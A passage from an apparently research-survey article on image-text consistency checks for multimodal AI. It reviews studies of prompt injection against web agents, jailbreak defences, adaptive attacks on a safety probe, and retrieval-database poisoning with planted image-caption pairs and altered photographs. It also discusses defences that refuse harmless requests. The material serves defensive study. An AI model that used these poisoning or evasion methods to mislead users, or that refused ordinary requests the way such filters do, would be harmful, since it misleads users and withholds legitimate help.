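One check on robot models failed when attackers adapted to it. These models receive images and an instruction and write a plan before they act. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a probe that scores whether the plan agrees with the instruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 against a simple attack, 0.493 against an attacker who knew what it measured, and 0.259 against one who adapted further. The paper treats this as a limit of probes that match object names, not as proof that consistency checks can't work. FlowGuard compares whole probability distributions, which may be harder to imitate.

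### Asking the model whether a request is dangerous

*DefenSee* presents its last step as a cross-modal consistency check, but the prompt calls for a judgement on whether the request could lead to a harmful, illegal or forbidden answer, not on whether image and text agree. The system first makes two altered versions of the image, one that marks important areas and one without the background. GPT-4o describes both, and the prompt combines these descriptions with the words from the image and the user's text, so a detail missing from the descriptions can't contribute to the judgement.

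On MM-SafetyBench, average attack success fell from about 47% to 1.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from about 41% to 0.08% for a LLaVA model. Most of this drop may come from the warning rather than the image analysis. AdaShield-A, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt without processing the image, reduced attack success to 8.1% for MiniGPT-4 and 0.18% for LLaVA.

Removing any one part of the image analysis also made little difference. In one test with 1,680 requests, about 30 attacks succeeded against the full system and 32 without the step that reads words in the image. Removing either of the other two parts raised the number to 38.

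The success rates average two measures. The first counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "avoid" and "It's important to note". A harmful answer could easily contain one of these phrases. The second measure, a judgement by GPT-4o, should catch some of the harmful answers that the first counts as refusals.

DefenSee refused 12% to 14% of 218 harmless requests, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which model. To limit such refusals, it skips the check for requests that resemble harmless examples. The team chose the thresholds for this step using data from the same two benchmarks it used for evaluation, so results on new data could be worse. The team did not test attackers who know about this step and make harmful requests resemble harmless ones.

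Results for the same defence also differ between papers. In the DefenSee tests, 33% to 36% of attacks on LLaVA succeeded with ECSO, compared with 39% to 43% without a defence. Yeon and colleagues tested plain harmful requests from the same collection and found that 10.4% succeeded with ECSO, compared with 38% without a defence. Differences between the LLaVA versions, the requests and the scoring rules may explain part of this gap. A defence's rank in a single paper is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

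### The right verdict on the wrong evidence

A guardrail, a model that checks inputs for another system, can correctly flag an attack for the wrong reason. Lee and Choi (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Verdict* with web agents, which operate websites for a user. The guardrail receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, and decides whether any text in the screenshot would divert the agent from the instruction. It must also quote that text and draw a box around it.

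This task requires a comparison, because the same on-screen text can fit one instruction and conflict with another. Lee and Choi added text to screenshots of real websites to make 9,954 pairs of instructions and screenshots, 62% of which contain text that conflicts with the instruction. They then ran two tests on the attacks that a model had detected:

- **Changed image:** They replaced the conflicting text with text that fits the instruction, in the same place and style. The correct verdict changes from "divergent" to "aligned".
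- **Changed instruction:** They wrote a new instruction that asks for exactly what the model had quoted, and had the model judge the two texts without the screenshot. The correct verdict is again "aligned".

In the table, average precision measures how well a model ranks attacks above harmless pages, and guessing would give 0.62. An attack counts as located if the model's box and the correct box overlap by at least 30% of their combined area.

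| Model | Average precision | Attacks detected and located | Correct after changed image | Correct after changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 64.0% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 45.3% | 69.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 42.6% | 60.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 4.7% | 65.5% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 1.8% | 22.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 20.1% | 46.3% | 89.8% |

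Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout have almost the same average precision, but Qwen3-VL-8B both detected and located nine times as many attacks. Part of that difference comes from Llama-4-Scout finding the right evidence but drawing its box in the wrong place. It quoted the right text for 91.3% of the attacks it detected. Gemma-3-27B did so for only 42.5% of the attacks it detected, which means many of its correct alarms were based on the wrong evidence.

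A model that finds the right text may still not compare it with the instruction. Qwen3-VL-32B located 94% of the attacks it detected, but it raised an alarm in about 41% of cases where the new instruction asked for exactly what the text said, apparently because the text looked like an attack. Even GPT-5.6-luna kept its alarm for a fifth of the changed images.

Lee and Choi then forced an explicit comparison. The model first looks for suspicious text without seeing the instruction and turns it into a short command. In a separate step, it judges whether following this command would deviate from the instruction. Llama-4-Scout's score for changed instructions rose from 29.9% to 91.2%, but Gemma-3-27B's fell from 52.9% to 27.0%, because a comparison can't help if the model quotes the wrong text.

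The method was less successful on whole screenshots. Qwen3-VL-32B detected 70.1% of the attacks, up from 48.2%, but it also flagged 33.1% of the screenshots with the fitting text, up from 19.8%. A command can differ from the instruction without conflicting with it, and a strict comparison treats any difference as a deviation.

Models wrote the instructions and the added texts, and people checked only some of the labels. Some texts meant to fit the instruction may therefore conflict with it, and a guardrail that kept flagging those cases would be correct.

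## What does a consistency check miss?

A consistency check that found every contradiction would still pass some false claims, because an image and a text can agree with each other and both be wrong.

A check tests whether the image *i* contradicts the claim *h*, written *i* ⊨ ¬*h* in section 1. The result is evidence about the world only if the image is genuine and shows the person, place and time that the claim is about. In that case, a claim that the image contradicts is false, and one that it supports is true. The check can't establish either condition. It also passes claims that the image neither contradicts nor supports, whether they are true or false.

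| | No contradiction found | Contradiction found |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | A photograph of a flooded street with the caption "Hamburg, this morning", taken there this morning | The report "no fracture" on a healthy patient, filed with another patient's X-ray, which shows a break |
| **Claim is false** | A similar photograph with the same caption, taken in another city ten years ago | The report "no fracture", filed with the patient's own X-ray, which shows a break |

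The two cells on the right can contain the same X-ray and the same words. Only the patient's identity differs, and neither the image nor the text contains it. A procedure that receives only those two inputs must therefore treat both cells alike, however good the model is. The two flood photographs raise the same problem if nothing in them shows the place or the date.

A consistency check misses false claims that create no detectable contradiction between image and text. This mainly happens when someone puts a misleading caption on a genuine photograph or plants false material in which the image and text agree.

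### Genuine photographs with the wrong caption

Researchers call an unaltered photograph paired with misleading text an out-of-context image. *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2025) gives the example of an article about Ed Sheeran at the Glastonbury festival, altered to name Harry Styles and the Isle of Wight instead. A picture of a singer on a festival stage fits both versions for anyone who recognises neither the singer nor the site.

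Their system checks one name at a time against the image, a task known as entity verification. Software first extracts the names of people, locations and events from the article. A vision-language model then answers a yes-or-no question about each, such as "Is Angela Merkel visible in the image?" For names the model may not recognize, the system collects up to 20 reference images from Google, Bing and the Wikidata database. The model compares the news photograph with each of them, and the system takes the majority answer.

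The next table shows the accuracy in percent, averaged over four open models from 2023 and 2024.

| Type of name | English news, photograph only | English news, with references | German news, photograph only | German news, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 64.0 | 78.8 | 66.0 | 76.5 |
| Location | 79.5 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 67.0 |
| Event | 72.5 | 73.8 | 64.3 | 80.5 |

Reference images helped with people and with events in the German news, but worsened the results for locations. For example, a search for the city of Liverpool returned pictures of the football club. Even a correct picture of Hannover may show a different landmark from the one in the news photograph.

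The accuracy figures need some caution, because most people named in a news article don't appear in its picture. The German collection lists 3,498 people, of whom 642 are visible. If the test used all of them, always answering "no" would have been right 82% of the time, more often than any of the four models. Some of the improvement may also come from models answering "no" more often rather than recognising people better.

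A second test was closer to checking a caption. The team replaced the names in each article and measured how often an original name scored higher than the replacements. They compared two vision-language models with an earlier method that uses specialised networks, including one for face recognition. Each cell gives the result for English news, then German news.

| Replacement | Earlier method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
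|---|---|---|---|
| Person of the same country and gender | 93%, 92% | 79%, 86% | 78%, 79% |
| Place 25 to 200 km away | 80%, 80% | 87%, 90% | 80%, 87% |
| Event of the same kind | 75%, 74% | 90%, 84% | 94%, 92% |

Face recognition still worked better for people, while the vision-language models did better on events. An editor's task is harder than this test because the editor has only the published caption, with no second version to rank it against.

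Neither test covers dates, which Tahmasebi and colleagues leave for future work. Reference images might show that a flooded street isn't in Hamburg, but not when the photograph was taken. The paper also describes earlier systems that search the web with both the image and the text and compare the results with the claim.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim progress on time and place in *ContextGuard-LVLM*, but their figures are not usable evidence. In the introduction, they describe the paper's results as "fabricated yet plausible". They also reuse three columns of results for cities, countries and continents from Tahmasebi and colleagues, and give two of them unrelated meanings, such as "Comparing Similar News".

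### False pairs in a retrieval database

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a database and give the model the best matches along with the question. Anyone who can add items to the database can try to plant false ones. Unlike the poisoned training pairs in section 3, whose captions didn't fit their images, a planted image and caption can match perfectly and still be false.

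Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested in *MM-POISONRAG* whether a similarity check catches a false image paired with a matching caption. In one example, the question is what colour dress a singer wore at a gala. The correct answer is black, but the planted image and its caption both depict a white dress. With one planted pair per question, the system gave the attacker's answer in up to 46% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the system's internals, and in up to 57% when the attacker knew the search model.

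The check flagged pairs with low CLIP similarity. The team set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of more than 50,000 ordinary pairs. The check caught none of the planted pairs in any of four versions of the attack, so flagging 5% of all pairs at random would have caught more. A second detector looked for odd wording and altered pixels. At the same false alarm rate, it caught between 3% and 10% of the planted pairs, which is close to chance.

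These failures have different causes. Two versions of the attack used images that the attacker optimised, starting from random noise, to look relevant to every question. Such an image works like the adversarial illusions in section 2, so a better check might detect that it doesn't show what its caption describes. But a better check wouldn't help with the white dress, because that picture matches its caption.

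In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) planted five image-text pairs for each of 50 questions in a database of 481,782 pairs. When the planted images matched their text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave the attacker's answer to 94% of the questions, and the average for eight models was 90%. Mismatched pairs raised Claude's figure to 98%. A perfect consistency check would have blocked the mismatched pairs, but an attacker who switched to matching ones would have lost only four percentage points. The attacker would, however, have needed knowledge of the search model, which the attack with mismatched pairs doesn't require.

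The system retrieved three items per question, and nearly all of them were planted, so the model had almost no genuine evidence to compare with them. This helps explain the high success rates.

### What the defences cost

Liu and colleagues tested several defences with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main target. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after each defence was added. The last column shows how often the system answered correctly without an attack.

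| Defence | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 94 → 74 | 98 → 95 | not given |
| Removing duplicate images | 94 → 94 | 98 → 54 | not given |
| Searching by image only | 95 → 60 | 100 → 85 | 95 → 35 |
| Searching by text only | 95 → 75 | 100 → 40 | 95 → 15 |
| Searching by each and merging the results | 95 → 65 | 100 → 85 | 95 → 60 |
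| Purifying all images | 88 → 22 | 96 → 92 | 82 → 70 |

The three search methods were tested on only 20 questions, and purification was tested on a second database with 335,135 pairs. Rewording also worked less well on that database, lowering the success of matching pairs by only one point.

Purification uses a diffusion model, as does one of the cleaning tools in section 2. It helped against matching pairs because the attacker had slightly altered the images in those pairs so that the search would find them. The mismatched pairs contained unaltered images, so purification made little difference. It would probably also miss a false pair whose image had no altered pixels, such as a newly generated picture of a white dress.

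Purifying the database took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or roughly one processor-second per image. An operator has to process each image only once, though the paper treats the computing time as a serious obstacle. The 12-point loss in correct answers seems more serious, because it affects users even when nobody attacks.

### X-rays and altered photographs

The attackers in these two studies knew which questions they were targeting. But in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted items in databases of chest X-rays and tissue images without knowing what users would ask. The planted items made up less than 1% of each database. Across five models and several medical tasks, performance fell by 8.78% on average.

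That average includes the many questions for which the system retrieved no planted item. The effect was much larger when it did retrieve one. On one set of multiple-choice questions about X-rays, GPT-5 scored 44% in those cases, compared with 81% over all questions with a clean database. The scale runs from 0% for guessing to 100% for a perfect score.

A filter for image-text consistency was more useful in the tests by Yang and colleagues than in those by Ha and colleagues. It cut the share of questions with at least one planted item in the top five results from 75.9% to 57.9%. Yang and colleagues call the success rate "largely unchanged", but none of their other six defences lowered the top-five figure as much. The planted reports changed details such as the severity of a finding, so some of them may have contradicted their own X-rays. The share of questions with a planted item as the top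 result fell only from 32.6% to 29.9%. The published results don't show how many genuine items the filter removed.

Two medical PhD candidates then searched for planted false reports among 200 texts. Their average F1 score was 0.09 when two of the texts were false and 0.49 when 20 were. They apparently judged the texts without the X-rays, so the result shows how hard it is to recognise the false reports from their wording alone, but not how well a doctor who could also see the images would do.

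In *Vis-Poison* (August 2026), Liang, Chen and colleagues changed one detail in a genuine photograph, such as a colour or the number of objects, and added the image to the database without any text. Some systems generate captions for the images they store. Such a caption describes the altered image and usually leaves out the changed detail, so a consistency check finds no mismatch.

The team tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with databases of 30,000 images. Between 40% and 65% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the search method. Even when a model could answer a question correctly without an image, showing it the altered image produced the attacker's answer 62% of the time. In a sample of 180 cases, an image-forgery detector blocked 4% of the images and text checks blocked 23% of the captions.

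### Would more retrieved items help?

Comparing several retrieved items can expose a false one if some of the others are genuine and relevant to the question. Liu and colleagues found that attacks using matching pairs succeeded much less often once the system retrieved more items than they had planted. The planted images looked different from the one in the question, and the model now also received genuine images that fitted better. With ten planted pairs per question, however, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% for every number of retrieved items they tried.

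A simple count shows why the number of planted items matters. Suppose an attacker plants *N* items that all rank above the genuine ones, and the system retrieves *k* items, with *k* larger than *N*. Then *k* − *N* of them are genuine, and they form a majority only if

*k* > 2*N*

The system has to retrieve at least 11 items if an attacker plants five, and at least 21 if the attacker plants ten. An attacker who knows about the comparison can plant more, just as the attacker in section 7 adapted to FlowGuard.

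Liang and colleagues measured a smaller benefit. Average success fell from 70.6% to 63.1% when the models received three images instead of one. The other two images were everyday photographs from COCO, which probably seldom showed the fact in question, so a genuine photograph of the same object might help more.

Ha and colleagues also found that their targeted attack was less effective on questions where the model received two items. They argue that a genuine item next to the planted one gives the model a chance to recover. That is plausible, but the system had answered only 21% to 26% of these questions correctly before the attack, and the comparison is between two different sets of questions.

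Retrieving more items also increases the chance of including a planted one. In the medical study, a planted item was the top result for 33% of questions but among the top five for 76%. A detector that compared the retrieved items with one another and removed outliers lowered the 76% figure by less than two percentage points, because the planted X-rays resembled typical images in the database.

### Evidence from outside the pair

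Several items from one database are not independent if the same person could have added them all. A separate source is harder to control, and the reference images for persons are some evidence that using one helps. They also show that the source must be specific enough, since a web search for a city may return nothing useful about the street in the photograph.

A model's own knowledge is another separate source, so an operator could ask each question with and without the retrieved images and flag every difference. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, this would have exposed every case in which an altered image replaced a correct answer. But genuine images raised the models' average accuracy from 49% to 84%, so at least a third of the answers changed from wrong to right, and each of those changes would have caused a false alarm.

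Provenance records, which list who made a file, when and where, and how it was later changed, could supply the missing facts. A record could give the date of the flood photograph or identify the patient in an X-ray, and a database could refuse items without a record from a known source. None of the studies in this section tested provenance records, so the case for them here is based only on reasoning. Many old pictures have no record, and a genuine record doesn't prevent someone from adding a false caption.

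Someone still has to compare the caption with the record. That is another consistency check, now with three inputs. For example, if the X-ray and its record belong to one patient but the report names another, the report is the inconsistent input.

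## What should a system do after it finds a contradiction?

How a system should respond to an alarm depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Section 1 showed that most alarms can be false when contradictions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital checks 10,000 pairs of X-rays and reports, of which 1% are contradictory, and that the check catches 90% of the contradictory pairs and wrongly flags 2% of the consistent ones. It flags 90 of the 100 contradictory pairs and 198 of the 9,900 consistent ones, so 90 of its 288 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

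If *q* is the share of contradictory pairs, *t* the share of them that the check catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

*qt* / [*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

The next table keeps *t* at 90% and *f* at 2% and varies *q*.

| Contradictory pairs | Alarms per 10,000 pairs | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 209 | 9 | 4% |
| 1% | 288 | 90 | 31% |
| 5% | 640 | 450 | 70% |
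| 20% | 1,960 | 1,800 | 92% |
| 50% | 4,600 | 4,500 | 98% |

The last row corresponds to a benchmark with equal numbers of contradictory and consistent pairs.

Two hospital studies show how low the share of confirmed alarms can be. Both tested software that extracts findings from the image and the report separately, then compares the two lists. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran such a product on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, and it flagged 5,289. A radiologist employed by the vendor kept 47 of these alarms, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant, about one alarm in 150. Clinical relevance is a stricter standard than contradiction, so some of the other alarms may have pointed to real but unimportant differences. The vendor's radiologist also spent only about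 three seconds on each alarm and may have dismissed some real errors, which the hospitals' radiologists would not have seen.

*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) covers 330 software alarms at a British hospital trust, of which 63 (19%) were confirmed. The software raised 36 alarms about rib fractures in roughly 9,900 X-rays, and two were correct. Its false alarm rate for rib fractures was about 0.3%, but unreported fractures were even rarer. Better image analysis would not have prevented 65 of the 109 alarms about lung nodules, which arose because the software didn't recognise the report's wording, such as "lesion" for "nodule".

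### Choosing a threshold by cost

Let a missed contradiction cost *M* and a false alarm cost *F*. If a pair is contradictory with probability *p*, ignoring it costs *pM* on average and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the check should flag every pair whose probability of contradiction is above 5%. This probability has to be calibrated to the hospital's own data, because a detector trained on data with many contradictions will usually overestimate it where contradictions are rare.

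The following table compares three assumed settings on 10,000 pairs, 100 of them contradictory. The last three columns give the total penalty, with one false alarm counted as 1.

| Setting | Caught | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.5% | 30 | 50 | 200 | 650 | 6,050 |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 10 | 198 | 248 | 398 | 2,198 |
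| Sensitive | 98% | 10% | 2 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,390 |

Each setting has the lowest total loss in one of the three columns. The best setting also depends on the share of contradictory pairs. If 10% of the pairs were contradictory and each miss counted as a loss of 20, the total loss would be 1,300 for the sensitive setting and 2,180 for the medium one.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. A radiologist may need a few seconds to dismiss a note in a review list, while a refusal to answer can delay treatment. A system can therefore use a low threshold for adding a note and a higher one for withholding an answer.

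### Six possible responses

Following the image makes sense when the text is only someone's account of that image. If a user misremembers a chart and writes that method A came first, the chart is the better source. The rule fails if the image shows the wrong patient. If a filing error pairs a healthy patient's correct report with an image of someone else's broken wrist, a system that follows the image will disregard the report and diagnose the healthy patient with a broken wrist.

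Following the text makes sense when its author knew more than the image shows. A radiologist who wrote "no fracture" may have seen three views of the wrist, while the system has only one, with a flaw that looks like a fracture. But if the radiologist forgot to change a template that said "no fracture", a system that follows the text repeats the mistake and the fracture goes untreated.

A system can weigh its sources by reliability instead of always preferring one. Suppose one report in 100 wrongly denies a fracture, one X-ray in 1,000 is in the wrong patient's file, and every such error causes a contradiction. The report is then at fault in about 91% of contradictions, but in the rest, following the image would give the patient someone else's diagnosis. Weighing sources also requires information about them. In *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a model inspects the titles and web addresses of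 retrieved items, then uses both text and image, uses only the text, or falls back on an answer without the unreliable evidence. The procedure has no image-only option, so it can't keep a good photograph and discard a false article.

*CARGO-VL* (2026) trains a model to switch to whichever source is correct and to abstain when both are wrong. Such training can help only if the input contains some sign of which source is correct, and a sharp X-ray from the wrong patient contains no such sign.

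Declining to answer prevents the model from passing on a false claim as fact. But at the rates assumed at the start of this section, 198 of the 288 refusals would be for consistent pairs. A refusal can also be unnecessary when the contradiction has nothing to do with the question, as when a user asks about a patient's heart and the report misdescribes a rib.

Asking the user works well if the user can settle the matter, for instance by checking the name on the X-ray. It fails if the user wrote the false claim and firmly believes it, or if a program sent the request and nobody can reply. In the MMPCBench tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification on 23% of the flawed questions. Qwen3-VL 235B more often stated an assumption and answered on that basis, doing so on 37% of them. Stating an assumption gives the user an immediate answer, but a hurried user may overlook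 the assumption.

A person can consult evidence that the system lacks. In the Dutch study, the hospitals' radiologists rejected three of the 47 selected alarms because earlier scans showed that the finding was known and unchanged. Popordanoska and colleagues also favour human review, since either source may be wrong. But reviewers can follow a mistaken alarm. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors corrected their diagnosis after AI advice in 4.1% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%. Review also fails when there are too many alarms to read carefully.

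A system can name the conflict, report what each source contains, and decline or ask for clarification in the same answer. *Tri-PvP* (2026) scores these behaviors separately. If an answer mentions a piano in the image and a clarinet in the text but doesn't say that they disagree, the user may miss the problem.

### Why not leave the choice to the model?

A model that receives no rule still follows one source or the other, and CLASH showed that this preference differs between models. The preference might be useful if it tracked which source was right. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured what it does track. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions with a passage and an image that supported different answers, blurred the images and replaced words in the passages. A simple formula predicted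 most of the models' preferences:

*s* = *s*₀ + βₜ*e*ₜ + βᵥ*e*ᵥ

Here *s* is the log odds of the text's answer over the image's, and *s*₀ is its value without either source. *e*ₜ and *e*ᵥ are the shifts that the text and the image each cause alone, and βₜ and βᵥ are fixed weights for a given model and dataset. Suppose *s*₀ is 0, *e*ₜ is +3 and *e*ᵥ is −2. If both weights are 1, *s* is 1 and the text's answer has a probability of 73%. If βₜ is 0.6 instead, *s* is −0.2 and the probability is 45%.

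The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth, including cases where both sources were degraded. A rule that the model follows only the stronger source explained 45% to 61%. The models therefore combine the two sources, which is sensible when one is blurred. With clean inputs, the text caused an average shift 1.4 to 3.8 times as large as the image did, probably because a clearly worded passage, true or false, states the answer directly, while an image needs interpretation.

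The form and order of the evidence also matter. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026), Lee, Yoon and Kim gave 13 models passages either as text or as a picture of the same text. They first asked each question five times without a passage and kept it only if the model always gave the same answer. Then they supplied a passage that supported a different answer. On ConflictQA, one of two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the passage's answer 32 percentage points more often when the passage was a picture. For GPT-5.4, the difference was 11 points. Two LLaVA models did so more often when it was text.

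In a second experiment, each model received two passages with different answers, one as text and one as a picture. The team tested both orders and also swapped which passage was the picture. If a model follows the picture for a share *I* of the questions and the text for a share *T*, its preference is

100 × (*I* − *T*) / (*I* + *T*)

which is 100 for a model that only ever follows the picture and −100 for one that only ever follows the text. The table shows six models on ConflictQA. The last column gives the share of cases in which reversing the order changed the source that the model followed.

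| Model | Preference, picture first | Preference, text first | Changed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | +4 | −19 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | −19 | +66 | 33% |
| InternVL3 8B | −93 | +59 | 67% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 34B | −82 | −86 | 1% |

Eight of the 13 models preferred the picture in one order and the text in the other. On NQ-Swap, the second dataset, six did. The paper gives opposite signs in two places for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on that dataset, so the correct number may be seven.

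Lee and colleagues used only pictures of text. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an order effect with photographs as well. They gave three models a photograph and a description with one false detail, and asked them to answer from the photograph. Placing the photograph after the description raised the share of answers that matched the photograph by 12 to 28 percentage points. For Idefics3, an open model, the share rose from 67% to 95% on one of the two photograph collections. Telling the models to prioritise the image in a conflict left at least 89% of the order effect in place.

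These results show that a model's default preference for image or text is a poor rule for resolving a contradiction. A hospital may store a report as typed text or as a scan, and its software may place the report before or after the X-ray. Neither choice affects whether the patient has a fracture, but either can change the model's answer. Instructions don't reliably fix this. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to consider both sources, its preference for the picture rose from 2 to 71 with the picture first. Further training of Qwen2.5-VL 7B moved its preference from +74 to +52 with the text first, but only from −69 to −67 with the picture first.

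Li, Wang and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the inputs, asking again and flagging any change in the answer. This requires a second run, and it would miss nearly all the conflicts given to LLaVA-v1.6 34B, which followed the text in almost every case. An operator can instead set a rule in advance for each kind of claim. For example, the system could take the patient's identity from the hospital record and send every disagreement about a fracture to a radiologist.

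### What a useful alarm contains

An alarm is more useful if it quotes the claim, marks the relevant part of the image and names the kind of conflict. If it shows only "inconsistent", the reviewer has to search the whole report and the whole image. For the broken wrist, the system could quote "no fracture", draw a box around the break and label the conflict as a denied finding. The label helps decide who should handle the case. A denied finding needs a radiologist, but if the report and the X-ray disagree about age, sex and body part, the files may have been mixed up, which a records clerk can trace.

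The quotation and the box also let a reviewer notice when a correct alarm rests on the wrong evidence, as some alarms did in the web-agent tests in section 7. A box isn't always possible. If a caption mentions a girl who isn't in the photograph, the system can only report that it found no girl anywhere in it.

No published study appears to have compared alarms about image-text contradictions with and without a marked region. Topff and colleagues gave their reviewer coloured maps of the suspicious areas, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unknown how much the maps contributed to the three-second reviews.

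The nearest evidence comes from lung cancer diagnosis. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, and the study analysed the answers of five of them. The "AI" results were invented and were deliberately wrong for 12 X-rays, including four with cancer that the AI called normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 33.0% with the wrong result, and 20.7% with the wrong result in the session where the AI also drew boxes. The AI drew boxes only on images it called abnormal, so these four X-rays had none. The team suggests that boxes on other X-rays saved the readers' attention. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the difference, and each percentage is based on only 20 readings.

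The eight healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal are more relevant to false alarms. Radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 51.4% of these patients' readings without AI, 86.0% with AI but no box, and 80.5% with AI and a box. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, so a box may do little to help reviewers reject a false alarm.

It could even make a false alarm more convincing. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Higher trust helps when an alarm is correct, but at the rates assumed at the start of this section, 69% of the alarms are false.
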